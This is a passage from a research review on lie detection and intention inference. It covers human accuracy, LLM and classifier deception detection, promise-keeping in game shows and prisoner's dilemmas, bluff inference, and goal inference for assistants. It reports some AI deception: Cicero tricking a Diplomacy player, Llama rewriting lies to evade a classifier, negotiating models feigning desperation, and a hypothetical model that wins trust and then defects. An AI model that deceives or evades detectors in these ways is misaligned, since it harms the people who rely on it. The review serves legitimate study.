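| o3 (reasoning) | 67.0% | 57.5% | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 94.5% | 55.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 69.5% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 29.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.5% | 79.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 52.5% | 92.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% |
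| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50.5% | 53.5% |

Averaged across three versions of the question, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews true and the ordinary models 71%. I would not put much weight on this difference, because it was reversed for the two DeepSeek models.

Changing the wording of the prompt cut the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated as truthful from two thirds to less than a third, and made it less accurate. A user who asks "could this be a lie?" may get a different verdict from one who asks neutrally about the same message.

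OpenAI's o3 did best, with 67–74.5% across the three questions. That matches the average for trained classifiers, but the reviews came from one of the flawed collections described above, in which genuine and fake reviews have different origins. The collection has also been public since 2011, so the models may have been trained on it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was negligible.

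General models did much worse with recordings of people. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They varied the type and length of conversation, whether the model received video or only sound, the proportion of lies, and the model's assigned persona. The model's highest accuracy was 57.7%, for people describing their feelings about friends, and it judged 71.7% of those statements truthful.

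With people who denied cheating, the bias reversed, and the model judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. In *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, an article for Michigan State University, Higley (2025) reports that in one study the model was right about 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. At those rates, it would be about 53% accurate if half the speakers were lying and 23% accurate if one in twenty were. A judge who believed everybody would instead become more accurate as lies became rarer.

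Markowitz and Levine tested a model on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. According to their preprint, the model scored below chance, and its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of lies was realistic. That figure comes from one condition in one study and reflects the model's tendency to judge statements as lies as much as its ability to detect them. Reversing all its verdicts would have given 84% accuracy, but nobody would know to do that in advance.

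The more than 19,000 AI participants Higley mentions were all the same model under different personas, so their number doesn't show that another model would behave similarly. None of these studies used a model from 2026. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024 and o3 from 2025, and general models have improved greatly since then.

Whether that improvement carries over to lie detection depends on what information the model has. A stronger model given only a short statement still has only the same weak cues to use. If it also has documents, earlier messages or web access, it can compare the person's claims with other evidence, as Levine advises people to do. A test that provides only the text of hotel reviews doesn't measure how well a model would do this.

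### Video, voices and borders

Miah and colleagues found that models able to process video had difficulty using the facial expressions, gestures and tone that it adds to the words, especially in recordings of real trials. This fits the human results, in which seeing the speaker as well as hearing them barely improved lie detection.

The datasets are also small. *DeceptionX* (2026) lists five. The courtroom collection has 121 clips, and the two laboratory collections have 325 and 320. With 121 clips, a system that scored 75% might have a true accuracy anywhere from about 67% to 83%, and the range is wider still because several clips show the same person. The largest collection comes from a game show and has 1,049 clips, 862 of them deceptive, so a program that called every clip a lie would score 82%.

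Results on these collections continue to improve. In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and Yue (2026) trained a multimodal language model (one that handles images and sound as well as text) to reason step by step about whether signals such as a person's words and expression conflict. They report higher accuracy than any earlier method on the standard benchmarks, along with better explanations. But an explanation can make a verdict more persuasive without making it more accurate, and record accuracy on a few hundred clips is weak evidence that the model can tell when strangers are lying in other settings.

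Governments have nevertheless tried such systems on travellers. One is iBorderCtrl, and if few travellers lie, most of the people it flags would be honest. Von Schenk and colleagues also mention that Frontex, the EU's border agency, has run pilot tests on asylum seekers.

Voice analysis also relies on weak cues. By Loconte and colleagues' conversion, the difference of 0.21 standard deviations in pitch would let a system that uses only pitch classify about 54% of speakers correctly.

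### Rewriting a lie to pass

Nearly all these tests assume that the liar does not try to defeat the software, but Pfründer and colleagues tested statements rewritten to fool it. They started with statements that their ModernBERT classifier had judged correctly and with high confidence. Either a person or a language model (Llama 3.3) then rewrote them to make lies seem true and truths seem false. Independent raters checked whether the rewrites still matched a summary of the original story, and the researchers discarded the human rewrites that matched worst.

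Of the lies that the classifier had originally caught with confidence, 90.6% passed as true after the language model rewrote them, and 52.7% passed after people rewrote them. These figures don't give the share of all lies that would pass. Even so, a detector this easy to evade is close to useless against someone with a chatbot.

The language model was much worse at the opposite task, making true statements look false. It succeeded with only 4.2% of them, while people succeeded with 52.2%. This matters less to ordinary users, since few want their honest statements to look like lies.

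The classifier's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 after the language model's rewriting, but an AUC of 0.77 means that truths still usually scored as more truthful than lies. A stricter threshold might therefore catch some of the missed lies, but whoever set it would need to know that the texts had been rewritten. It would also flag more honest people whose texts had not been rewritten.

Many people now use a language model to improve their emails and applications without intending to fool anyone. The experiment did not test this kind of editing. If it has even part of the same effect, classifiers trained on unedited text will miss more lies as such editing becomes more common.

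### What people do with a machine's verdict

A lie detector affects the person under suspicion only if somebody acts on its output. Von Schenk and colleagues studied whether people do, using their classifier for statements about weekend plans. Each of 2,040 people read one statement and decided whether to accuse its author of lying. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus, and they earned £0.50 for a correct judgment.

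A quarter of the participants had no access to the classifier, and another quarter automatically saw its verdict. The rest could request the verdict for £0.05, but half of them then learned that it was unavailable and got their money back.

| | Statements judged to be lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 19% | 46% |
| Verdict shown automatically | 30% | 56% |
| Verdict available for a fee | 32% | 51% |
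| Classifier alone | 64% | 67% |

Without the classifier, people knew that 50% of authors were lying but accused far fewer. Seeing the classifier's verdict increased accusations by more than half. 87% of people agreed when the classifier labeled a statement true, but only 40% agreed when it labeled one a lie.

About a third of the people offered the verdict chose to pay for it, and those who received a verdict of "lie" accused the author 85% of the time. They do not seem to have been more suspicious by nature, because people who requested a verdict but were refused one accused only 28% of authors, not reliably more than people who had never asked for one.

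The two results are consistent if most people ignore a verdict they didn't ask for. Suppose that 31% of the people who were shown the verdict without asking followed it as closely as the buyers did, and that the rest accused about 20% of authors whatever the verdict. Then 40% of the statements flagged as lies and 15% of those marked true would have led to accusations. The actual figures were 40% and 13%.

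Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a classifier may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto the machine. Their data only partly support this. People were more likely to request a verdict if they thought the classifier was better than they were, but how guilty they would feel about a false accusation made no difference to whether they requested one. The cost and the stakes were tiny, and people may behave differently when the accused is a colleague or a partner.

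A 2026 study by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, examined how people combine their own opinion with a machine's. According to PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, human involvement did not improve the results in either of two scenarios, and made them worse where the AI was highly accurate. People resisted the AI's accusations even when it was confident. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and are wary of accusing someone falsely. The task was hypothetical and used only text, with no reward for accuracy. But Kleinberg and Verschuere had also found that human judgment reduced the accuracy of their classifier for future plans.

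Leaving the decision to the machine makes sense only where lies are common, as they are in these experiments. If 50 people in 1,000 were lying about their plans, the classifier of von Schenk and colleagues would on its own catch 40 of them and wrongly accuse about 447 of the 950 honest people. If people saw its verdicts automatically and treated them as they did in the experiment, they would catch 17 liars and wrongly accuse about 245 honest people, raising overall accuracy from 54% to 72%. This assumes that people would be just as reluctant to accuse when lies are rarer, which nobody has tested. People who asked for the verdict would prevent far fewer false accusations, because they nearly always followed it.

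## Predicting whether people keep promises and how long they hold out

A classifier trained on statements about plans can predict whether the writer is sincere, but not whether the plans will happen. To study commitments, researchers need data on whether people kept their promises, which comes mostly from games played for money.

In the standard game, the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan used a version that paid each player $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other player does, so someone who cares only about money will promise to cooperate and then defect.

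### Forecasts after a conversation

Frank and his colleagues had 99 students, all strangers, talk in groups of three for half an hour. The students knew the game would follow. Each then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled them with this one and two others. Across all six, the odds that people predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected, with an uncertainty range of 1.34 to 3.57. If cooperators and defectors were equally common and equally easy to recognise, accuracy would be about 60%, with a range of 54% to 65%.

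The six studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. In the first of the three new studies, people showed no ability to predict their partners' choices (an odds ratio of 0.90), while in the third the odds ratio was 4.00. The first new study had the largest groups, with up to four people, so each person may have learned less about each partner, but six studies are too few to test that explanation. The pooled figure excludes players who openly said they would defect, because their partners always predicted it correctly.

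Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to how Frank's team measured chance. The team reported accuracy 11 points above what people would have scored by making the same number of "cooperate" predictions and assigning them at random. If 70% of players cooperate and people predict cooperation 80% of the time, random assignment would be right 62% of the time, but predicting cooperation for everyone would be right 70% of the time. Belot and colleagues conclude that, measured against that simpler rule, the participants did no better than chance. The odds ratio still shows that the predictions contained some information about individuals, but not enough to beat predicting cooperation for everyone.

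Accurate prediction may also depend on people knowing that a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then announced a prisoner's dilemma. About 66% of the choices were to cooperate. When the students guessed how the others had treated them, they were right 109 times out of 206. Random assignment would have given about 108 correct guesses, and guessing "cooperate" every time would have given 136.

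The students seem mostly to have projected their own behaviour onto their partners, since 87% of their guesses matched what they had just done to that partner. They made their own choice first, so some may have guessed that a partner had defected to justify their own defection. People who watched a video of the conversation and knew about the game guessed at chance. Those who learned about the game only after watching came close to beating chance, but only when judging the opposite sex, which the researchers had not predicted. An earlier study had linked crossed arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face to selfish choices, but here these gestures predicted neither what players did nor what others guessed.

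Players talking before a game can say what they intend to do in it only if they already know about the game. The forecaster can then judge how credible those statements are.

### What a promise is worth

Television game shows have recorded many such promises, with far more money at stake than a laboratory can offer. Belot and colleagues studied 69 episodes of a Dutch show in which two finalists each chose to share or grab a pot of money, typically €1,683. If both grabbed, neither got anything. The finalists made short speeches to each other before choosing, and 43% shared.

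The researchers showed a few episodes to each of 169 people, who estimated the probability that each finalist would share. After the speeches, their estimates were 7 percentage points higher for finalists who shared (roughly 56%) than for those who grabbed (roughly 49%). The difference is real, but both figures are close to 50%. When the researchers counted every estimate above 50% as a prediction of sharing, the observers were right 52% of the time. Predicting that everyone would grab would have been right 57% of the time.

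The observers had a much better cue available than they realised.

| What the finalist said | Share who kept to it or shared anyway |
|---|---|
| Promised to share without being asked | 73% |
| Promised to share when the host asked | 26% |
| Made no explicit promise | 28% |

An unprompted promise raised the rate of sharing by 45 percentage points, but it raised observers' estimates by only about 5. Women were 19 points more likely to share than men, but observers estimated a difference of only 8. The observers chose good cues but gave them too little weight, whereas people in Hartwig and Bond's lens-model analysis gave cues to lying more weight than they deserved.

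Almost every finalist said yes to the host's question, so the answers alone did not help predict who would share. But observers seemed able to tell which answers were true. They raised their estimates by 10 points for finalists who were telling the truth and lowered them by 4 for those who were lying. They could not distinguish true from false promises that finalists had volunteered. Belot and colleagues suggest that a surprise question makes a lie harder to disguise. However, the host asked only 19 finalists, about five of whom shared, so a few unusually transparent people could have produced the result.

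### People and an algorithm on *Golden Balls*

At the end of the British show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each chose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged more than £13,000. They first talked for about 20 seconds, and in more than 83% of these conversations at least one of them said they intended to split. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) studied 430 contestants, 46% of whom stole.

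The study used software to measure each contestant's facial expressions, gaze direction, and vocal pitch and loudness. It also recorded the number of words, how positive they were, whether the contestant made an explicit promise, and the contestant's age, gender and prize. An algorithm learned from 302 contestants how these cues related to stealing, then predicted whether the other 128 stole. In a separate experiment, 615 people each watched 20 conversations and made their own predictions.

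| | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 53.5% | 65.6% |
| AUC | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Predicted a split, but the contestant stole | 24.7% | 14.8% |
| Predicted a steal, but the contestant split | 21.8% | 19.5% |

The algorithm did better than about 91% of the people. When it rated one contestant 10 points more likely to steal than another, the real difference averaged nearly 10 points, compared with about one point when people gave ratings 10 points apart. Telling people the outcome after each prediction did not improve their accuracy, and people who watched with the sound off were no better than chance.

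The algorithm's 65.6% accuracy comes from a test on only 128 contestants, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 74%. The 65.6% also doesn't measure how well software reads faces, because the algorithm's most important inputs included age and the size of the prize, which are unrelated to how anyone behaved in the conversation. Contestants above the median age were 30% less likely to steal than younger ones.

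As on the Dutch show, promises helped predict what contestants would do, and those who made an explicit, unconditional promise were about 43% less likely to steal. Contestants who used more positive words stole more often. Quieter contestants stole more often in a simple comparison, but once the algorithm accounted for other factors, it associated loudness with stealing. The direction also reversed for sadness, so it is risky to rely on any one of these cues.

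### Why earlier warnings work better

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then tested whether people would use the algorithm's forecasts. Another 597 people all watched the same 20 conversations. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on four of the videos, each giving the algorithm's prediction that the contestant was very likely or very unlikely to steal. One of these groups saw the label before the video and the other saw it afterwards. Three of the four labels were correct, but the researchers did not tell participants how accurate the algorithm was.

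| | No label | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" videos | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" videos | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| AUC on these videos | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Both groups had the same information by the time they answered, so the order should not have mattered. The researchers attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Somebody who has read "very likely to steal" watches the video for signs of it, while somebody who watches the video first forms an opinion and then judges the algorithm against it. Participants' own accounts fit this explanation, as 71% of those who saw the label first said they had followed it or combined it with their own view, compared with 35% of those who saw it afterwards.

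The groups rated the algorithm about equally accurate, so differences in its perceived accuracy do not explain the result. People who saw the label first were not using it to save effort, since they spent about as long on the videos as the others. They were also about three points more accurate than the others on unlabelled videos, apparently by luck, but the labels still helped after the researchers adjusted for this.

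Timing may also explain why people overruled Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier for future plans, since they saw its output only after reading the statement. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy reviewed 13 studies of algorithmic advice. The nine that gave the advice early found that it affected decisions, while the four that gave it late found little or no effect. The studies also differ in many other ways, including whether the users were experts.

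A label sways viewers more if they see it early, whether or not it is right. Among the test contestants about whom the algorithm was confident, its forecasts that someone was "very unlikely" to steal were right 79% of the time. Its "very likely" forecasts were right only 64% of the time, so more than a third of the people it marked as probable thieves went on to split. Showing a warning in advance therefore protects viewers from the thieves but also makes them more suspicious of honest contestants the algorithm has misjudged.

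### How accurate is accurate enough?

Whether 54% or 66% is good enough depends on the stakes. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two kinds of people to work out when a disposition to keep agreements in one-off dealings benefits the person who has it. A "constrained maximiser" (a cooperator, for short) cooperates with anyone they recognise as having the same disposition and refuses to cooperate with others. A "straightforward maximiser" (a defector) cheats whenever they would benefit.

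The payoffs run from 1 for cheating a cooperator down to 0 for being the one cheated. In between are *c*, what each side gets if both cooperate, and *u*, what each gets if neither does, with *c* larger than *u*. Three probabilities complete the picture:

- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen person is a cooperator.
- *p* is the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other, and so cooperate.
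- *q* is the chance that, when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator fails to recognise the defector but the defector recognises the cooperator, and so cheats them.

Everyone gets *u* if nothing else happens. A cooperator gains *c* − *u* by cooperating with another cooperator and loses *u* when a defector cheats them. A defector gains 1 − *u* by cheating a cooperator. On average they get:

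cooperator: *u* + *rp*(*c* − *u*) − (1 − *r*)*qu*

defector: *u* + *rq*(1 − *u*)

Cooperators do better if the first line is larger than the second. Subtracting *u* from both and dividing by *rq*(*c* − *u*) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*c* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u* / (*r*(*c* − *u*))

The first term on the right reflects the temptation to cheat. The second reflects cooperators' losses to defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

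Dividing the payoffs in Frank's game by three gives *c* = 2/3 and *u* = 1/3. If half the population are cooperators, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. To simplify, we can treat *p* as the accuracy with which people recognise one another's disposition and *q* as the error rate. An accuracy of 54% then gives a *p*/*q* ratio of 1.2, the 60% implied by the six conversation studies gives 1.5, and the *Golden Balls* algorithm's 65.6% gives 1.9. Breaking even takes an accuracy of 75%, which gives a ratio of exactly 3.

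The simplification does not change the ratio if each person judges independently with accuracy *a*. Two cooperators then recognise each other with probability *a* × *a*, and a defector gets away with cheating with probability (1 − *a*) × *a*, so the ratio is still *a*/(1 − *a*). If defectors cheat without needing to recognise anybody, the required accuracy rises to about 79%.

The required accuracy can be much lower with different payoffs. If *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.1, cooperation is worth nearly as much as cheating and far more than having no deal, and an accuracy of 56% is enough when half the population are cooperators. The condition also leaves out reputation, guilt and the prospect of meeting again. More than half of *Golden Balls* contestants split although nobody could predict their choices well, so people evidently have other reasons for keeping their word.

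### When only one side can read the other

Gauthier's condition treats both sides as equally perceptive. Suppose that cooperators and defectors are both 75% accurate, the level at which keeping agreements works out as well as breaking them in Frank's game. Defectors then obtain a system that is 95% accurate. Cooperators still recognise each other with probability 0.75 × 0.75, but defectors succeed in cheating them with probability 0.25 × 0.95. The ratio of the first probability to the second falls from 3 to about 2.4, and defecting becomes the better strategy, although cooperators are as perceptive as before.

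Better insight also lets people choose whom to deal with. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Myagkov and Orbell point out that people have reason to seek out partners who will cooperate, to persuade those partners that they will do the same, and to see through such persuasion by others. Defectors also benefit from finding cooperators, because the more reliably people keep promises, the safer they are to cheat. In Frank's game, a defector who meets people at random, half of whom always cooperate, makes $2 on average. If the defector picks only people whom a 75% accurate system identifies as cooperators, three quarters of them will cooperate, and the average rises to $2.50.

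The same system would help an honest person choose partners. Someone who always cooperates makes $1 on average with random partners and $1.50 with partners chosen by the system. The danger comes when only one side has the system, as is usual when a company's software deals with a customer.

### Promises made to machines

Chatbots can also make promises, and people respond to them. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The students knew they were playing against an AI. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another with the same partner, so cooperating could benefit them later. Some students could chat with the model for three minutes before each game, some could chat before every round, and some could not chat.

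A single exchange before the game raised students' cooperation from 49% to 84%. The share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 45% to 81%, and chatting before every round added almost nothing. The model's behavior hardly changed. It cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games with or without a chat, so the conversation worked almost entirely by changing what students did. The estimated share of students whose strategy was always to defect fell from 40% to almost zero.

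The first version of the paper, from March 2026, had no group without chat. It compared its results with another team's data on human pairs and concluded that people trusted the AI less than they trusted one another. For the revised version, the researchers tested their own human pairs and found the reverse. Both sides cooperated in 83% of rounds when students played the AI and in 69% when they played another student. Some of that difference may come from chat time, since human pairs had 40 seconds before each round and students facing the AI had two minutes. The students who chatted with the AI were also at a different university from both comparison groups, but that is unlikely to explain an increase as large as the one from 49% to 84%.

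The researchers also report that students were more inclined to cooperate unconditionally with the AI than with another person. The evidence for this is weak because, until somebody defects, a student who would always cooperate behaves the same as one who would retaliate against defection, and fewer than one round in six came after a defection in the games with chat. If the finding is right, it matters when only one side has insight into the other, because an unconditional cooperator is the easiest partner to exploit.

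In this experiment the trust was justified, because when cooperation broke down after a chat, the human had usually defected first. But each new game began with a chat and no past moves, so at that point the students could judge the model only by its words. A company that wanted its model to win trust and then defect could presumably have it open with the same conversation, though the experiment didn't test this.

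### Inferring how long someone will hold out

Players carried out threats much less reliably than they kept promises. When players had said they would cooperate as long as their partner did, they followed through in 94–98% of the cases that tested it. When they had threatened to punish a defection and the partner then defected, they carried out the threat in only 54 of 108 cases. These counts combine students with the model, which made most of these promises and threats, so they don't measure human honesty alone.

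There is less evidence on how well people infer resolve, such as whether a threat or a refusal is serious. Belot and colleagues describe an experiment by Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten in which bargainers had high or low costs that only they knew. Observers guessed the costs correctly 55% of the time. Ockenfels and Selten thought that even this small success came from visible facts, such as how long the bargaining lasted, rather than from involuntary signs.

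Visible facts can be informative if the observer knows how to weigh them. Suppose a seller believes a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. The seller asks for 140, and the buyer refuses. Buyers whose limit is below 140 always refuse, and the rest refuse 30% of the time as a bluff.

- Before the refusal, the chance that the limit is below 140 is 40%.
- The chance of a genuine refusal is therefore 0.40, and the chance of a bluff is 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18.
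- Refusals happen with probability 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58, and 0.40/0.58, or 69%, of them are genuine.

The probability that a refusal is genuine depends heavily on how often people bluff. If nobody did, a refusal would prove that the buyer's limit was below 140. If 60% of the buyers who could pay 140 bluffed, only 53% of refusals would be genuine. A seller facing one buyer can do little more than guess the bluffing rate, but a company with records of thousands of negotiations can estimate it.

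A system that recognised bluffs would be valuable to the seller even if it was often wrong. Suppose the seller could get 100 elsewhere and, after the refusal, either insists on 140 or drops to 120, and the buyer now accepts any price within their limit. Always insisting earns an average of 12.4 above the 100, and always dropping the price earns 13.1. If a system correctly classifies 75% of bluffs and 75% of genuine refusals, and the seller insists only when it indicates a bluff, the average rises to 16.0, which is 22% more than the seller earns by always dropping the price.

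Part of that gain comes from bluffers who now pay 140 when they would have paid 120. But when the system indicates a bluff, there is a 43% chance that the buyer really can't pay 140, and some of these buyers lose a deal at 120 that would have suited both sides. The 75% accuracy is an assumption, based on the approximate average for software that detects lies in text. Accuracy on refusals may differ and would need to be tested.

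### Reading intentions in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, using promises, threats and bluffs, and then all write down their moves at once. Nothing forces them to do what they agreed. *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy*, which Meta's researchers published in 2022, presented Cicero, an AI system that played the game with people in ordinary language.

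Cicero first predicted each player's moves from the positions on the board and the messages it had exchanged, using a model trained on human games. On its own, such a model is easy to mislead, because in human games a message that mentions an agreement usually follows a real one. An opponent could invent an agreement, and the model would expect both sides to honour it. Cicero therefore adjusted its predictions with a planning algorithm, which assumed that players would look for moves that served their interests while staying fairly close to how people normally play. It then chose its own move and the move it wanted from the player it was writing to, and a language model wrote a message to fit both. It repeated the process as new messages came in.

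In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. These results don't show how much of its success came from reading people. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between Cicero and people and concluded that it won through strategy and that its ability to deceive and persuade was limited. It did sometimes deceive, and Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England and then offered England its support.

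In Diplomacy, the moves on the board also help expose lies. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan et al., 2025) presents a detector that works out what a player is proposing, calculates how each side would fare if the other kept or broke the deal, and combines this with features of the wording. It was much more precise than a language model tested for comparison, which wrongly flagged many honest messages. This supports Levine's advice to judge what people say against its context. However, each player's incentives can be calculated from the rules of Diplomacy, which is rarely possible in a job interview or a loan application.

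### Bargaining with language models and individual prices

Language models can also negotiate over prices, and the same bluffs work on them as on people. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024) had models bargain with one another and found that a model could improve its results against GPT-4 by about 20% by pretending to be desperate. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. But the experiment shows a general difficulty with inferring need from words, because people and models will learn to look needy if it brings them a better deal.

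A seller can avoid the problem by studying what buyers do instead of what they say. In individualised pricing, a company estimates the most each customer would pay and sets that customer's price accordingly. Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested this with the recruitment company ZipRecruiter, whose customers are businesses. They offered new customers randomly chosen prices, recorded who bought, and estimated how willingness to pay varied with the details customers gave at registration. They then tested the resulting individual prices on other customers.

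They estimated that individual prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price for everyone. Customers as a group would be worse off, but more than 60% of them would pay less than the single price. The minority whom the model had identified as willing to pay more would lose. A business choosing a recruitment service may be willing to pay more simply because it has a larger budget. A person may accept a high price because they are rich or because they urgently need the product, and training a model only on who buys at what price doesn't teach it to distinguish the two.

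## Working out a person's goal in order to help

Unlike a pricing model, an assistant usually has to infer why a person acts as they do in order to help them. The standard method is **inverse planning**, which starts from the person's actions and looks for the goal that would make them sensible. It reverses ordinary planning, which looks for actions that will achieve a given goal.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) traces the method to work by the cognitive scientist Chris Baker and his colleagues, among them Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, in 2007 and 2009. They used it to model how people understand one another. It relies on Bayes' rule, which also gave the chance that a buyer's refusal was genuine:

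P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the goal was before the person acted. The middle term is the chance that someone with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all possible goals still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

People don't always choose the best action, so the model makes good actions more likely without ruling out bad ones:

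P(action | goal) = exp(βQ) / (the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions)

Here *Q* is how well the action serves the goal, and β is how reliably the person picks the better action. A person with a β of zero acts at random, while one with a very high β almost never makes a mistake.

### A wrong turn in the hallway

Suppose a woman at home wants either her glasses, which are in the study, or her medicine, which is in the kitchen. At this time of day, she wants the medicine 70% of the time. At a junction in the hallway, she turns left. The study is 10 steps away if she turns left and 12 if she goes straight on. The kitchen is 14 steps away if she turns left and 10 if she goes straight on. Let *Q* be minus the number of steps, and let β be 0.5.

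- If she wants her glasses, she turns left with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶) = 0.731.
- If she wants her medicine, she turns left with probability e⁻⁷/(e⁻⁷ + e⁻⁵) = 0.119.
- Multiplying by the priors gives 0.30 × 0.731 = 0.219 for the glasses and 0.70 × 0.119 = 0.083 for the medicine.
- The chance that she wants her glasses is therefore 0.219/(0.219 + 0.083), or about 72%.

One step later, she turns round. From that point, the study is 9 steps away and the kitchen 13 if she carries on, and both are 11 steps away if she turns round. Turning round therefore makes sense only if she wants the medicine, but the model's conclusion depends heavily on β.

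| Value of β in the model | Chance she wants her glasses, after the left turn | After she turns round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 49% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 96% |
| Either, equally likely at first | 86% | 51% |

With β at 2, the model treats a wrong turn at the junction as almost impossible. When she turns round, either that first turn or her new direction must be a mistake, and the model assigns more probability to the smaller mistake, which is that she is now walking away from her glasses. If β is too low, her movements reveal little about her goal. At 0.1, the left turn raises the probability that she wants her glasses only from 30% to 37%.

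One remedy, shown in the last row, is to treat β as unknown and infer it along with the goal. Turning round is evidence that she makes mistakes, and it raises the probability of the lower β to 96%. Another remedy is to model more realistically how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning part of the way, acting and then planning again. Its program inferred goals accurately even from sequences of actions that included failure and backtracking, and did better than earlier Bayesian methods.

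Neither remedy deals with mistaken beliefs. If she turned left because she wrongly thought her medicine was in the study, she acted sensibly, but a model with any β above zero will count the turn as evidence that she wants the glasses. To avoid this error, the model has to infer what she believes as well as what she wants.

### Why a helpful machine would ask

A household robot could save someone a walk by fetching whatever they want. In an **assistance game**, a person and a machine share a payoff, but only the person knows the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits earlier work on "hidden-goal" problems by Alan Fern and colleagues.

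Suppose that fetching the right thing is worth 10 to both of them, fetching the wrong thing is worth −10, and asking a question subtracts 1 because it interrupts her. After the left turn, the robot that uses a β of 0.5 is 72% sure that she wants her glasses. Fetching them is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 10, or 4.4 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot should ask. It could also wait, since her next step may answer the question without interrupting her. Fetching without asking is the best choice only if the robot is more than 95% sure.

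This reason to ask depends on both assumptions of the game. If the robot earned 10 for delivering anything at all, asking would only reduce its reward by 1. A robot that is wrongly certain of what she wants also calculates no benefit from asking. With β set at 2, the robot would fetch the glasses after the left turn. It would still fetch them after she turned round, although a better model would then estimate the chance that she wants them at about half.

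Such games are hard to solve for realistic goals. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier work used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting certain gemstones. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is closer to the range a real assistant faces. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over repeated encounters. These methods guarantee about 63% of the best joint strategy's reward. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption in computer science, that no efficient method can guarantee more.

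### Combining actions with instructions

People usually speak as well as act, and they leave out whatever the situation makes obvious. Someone who puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives wants three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system built to infer a person's goal from both their words and their actions.

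For each goal the person might have, CLIPS works out a plan for the person and the assistant together. It then calculates how likely the person's moves would be under that plan, using the formula above with a range of values for β. It also picks out a few important actions from the plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to describe those actions in the words they used. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior gives the probability of each goal. CLIPS then takes the action that minimises the expected cost of reaching the goal, given these probabilities.

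An assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of a person's goal. Otherwise, if it has not moved yet, it could conclude that the person is pursuing a goal that needs no help.

In the main test, a player tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and keys open doors of the same colour. The player might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 such problems and gave 15 to each of 100 people.

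| | Probability assigned to the true goal | Correlation with people's average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Inverse planning from the instruction only | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 |

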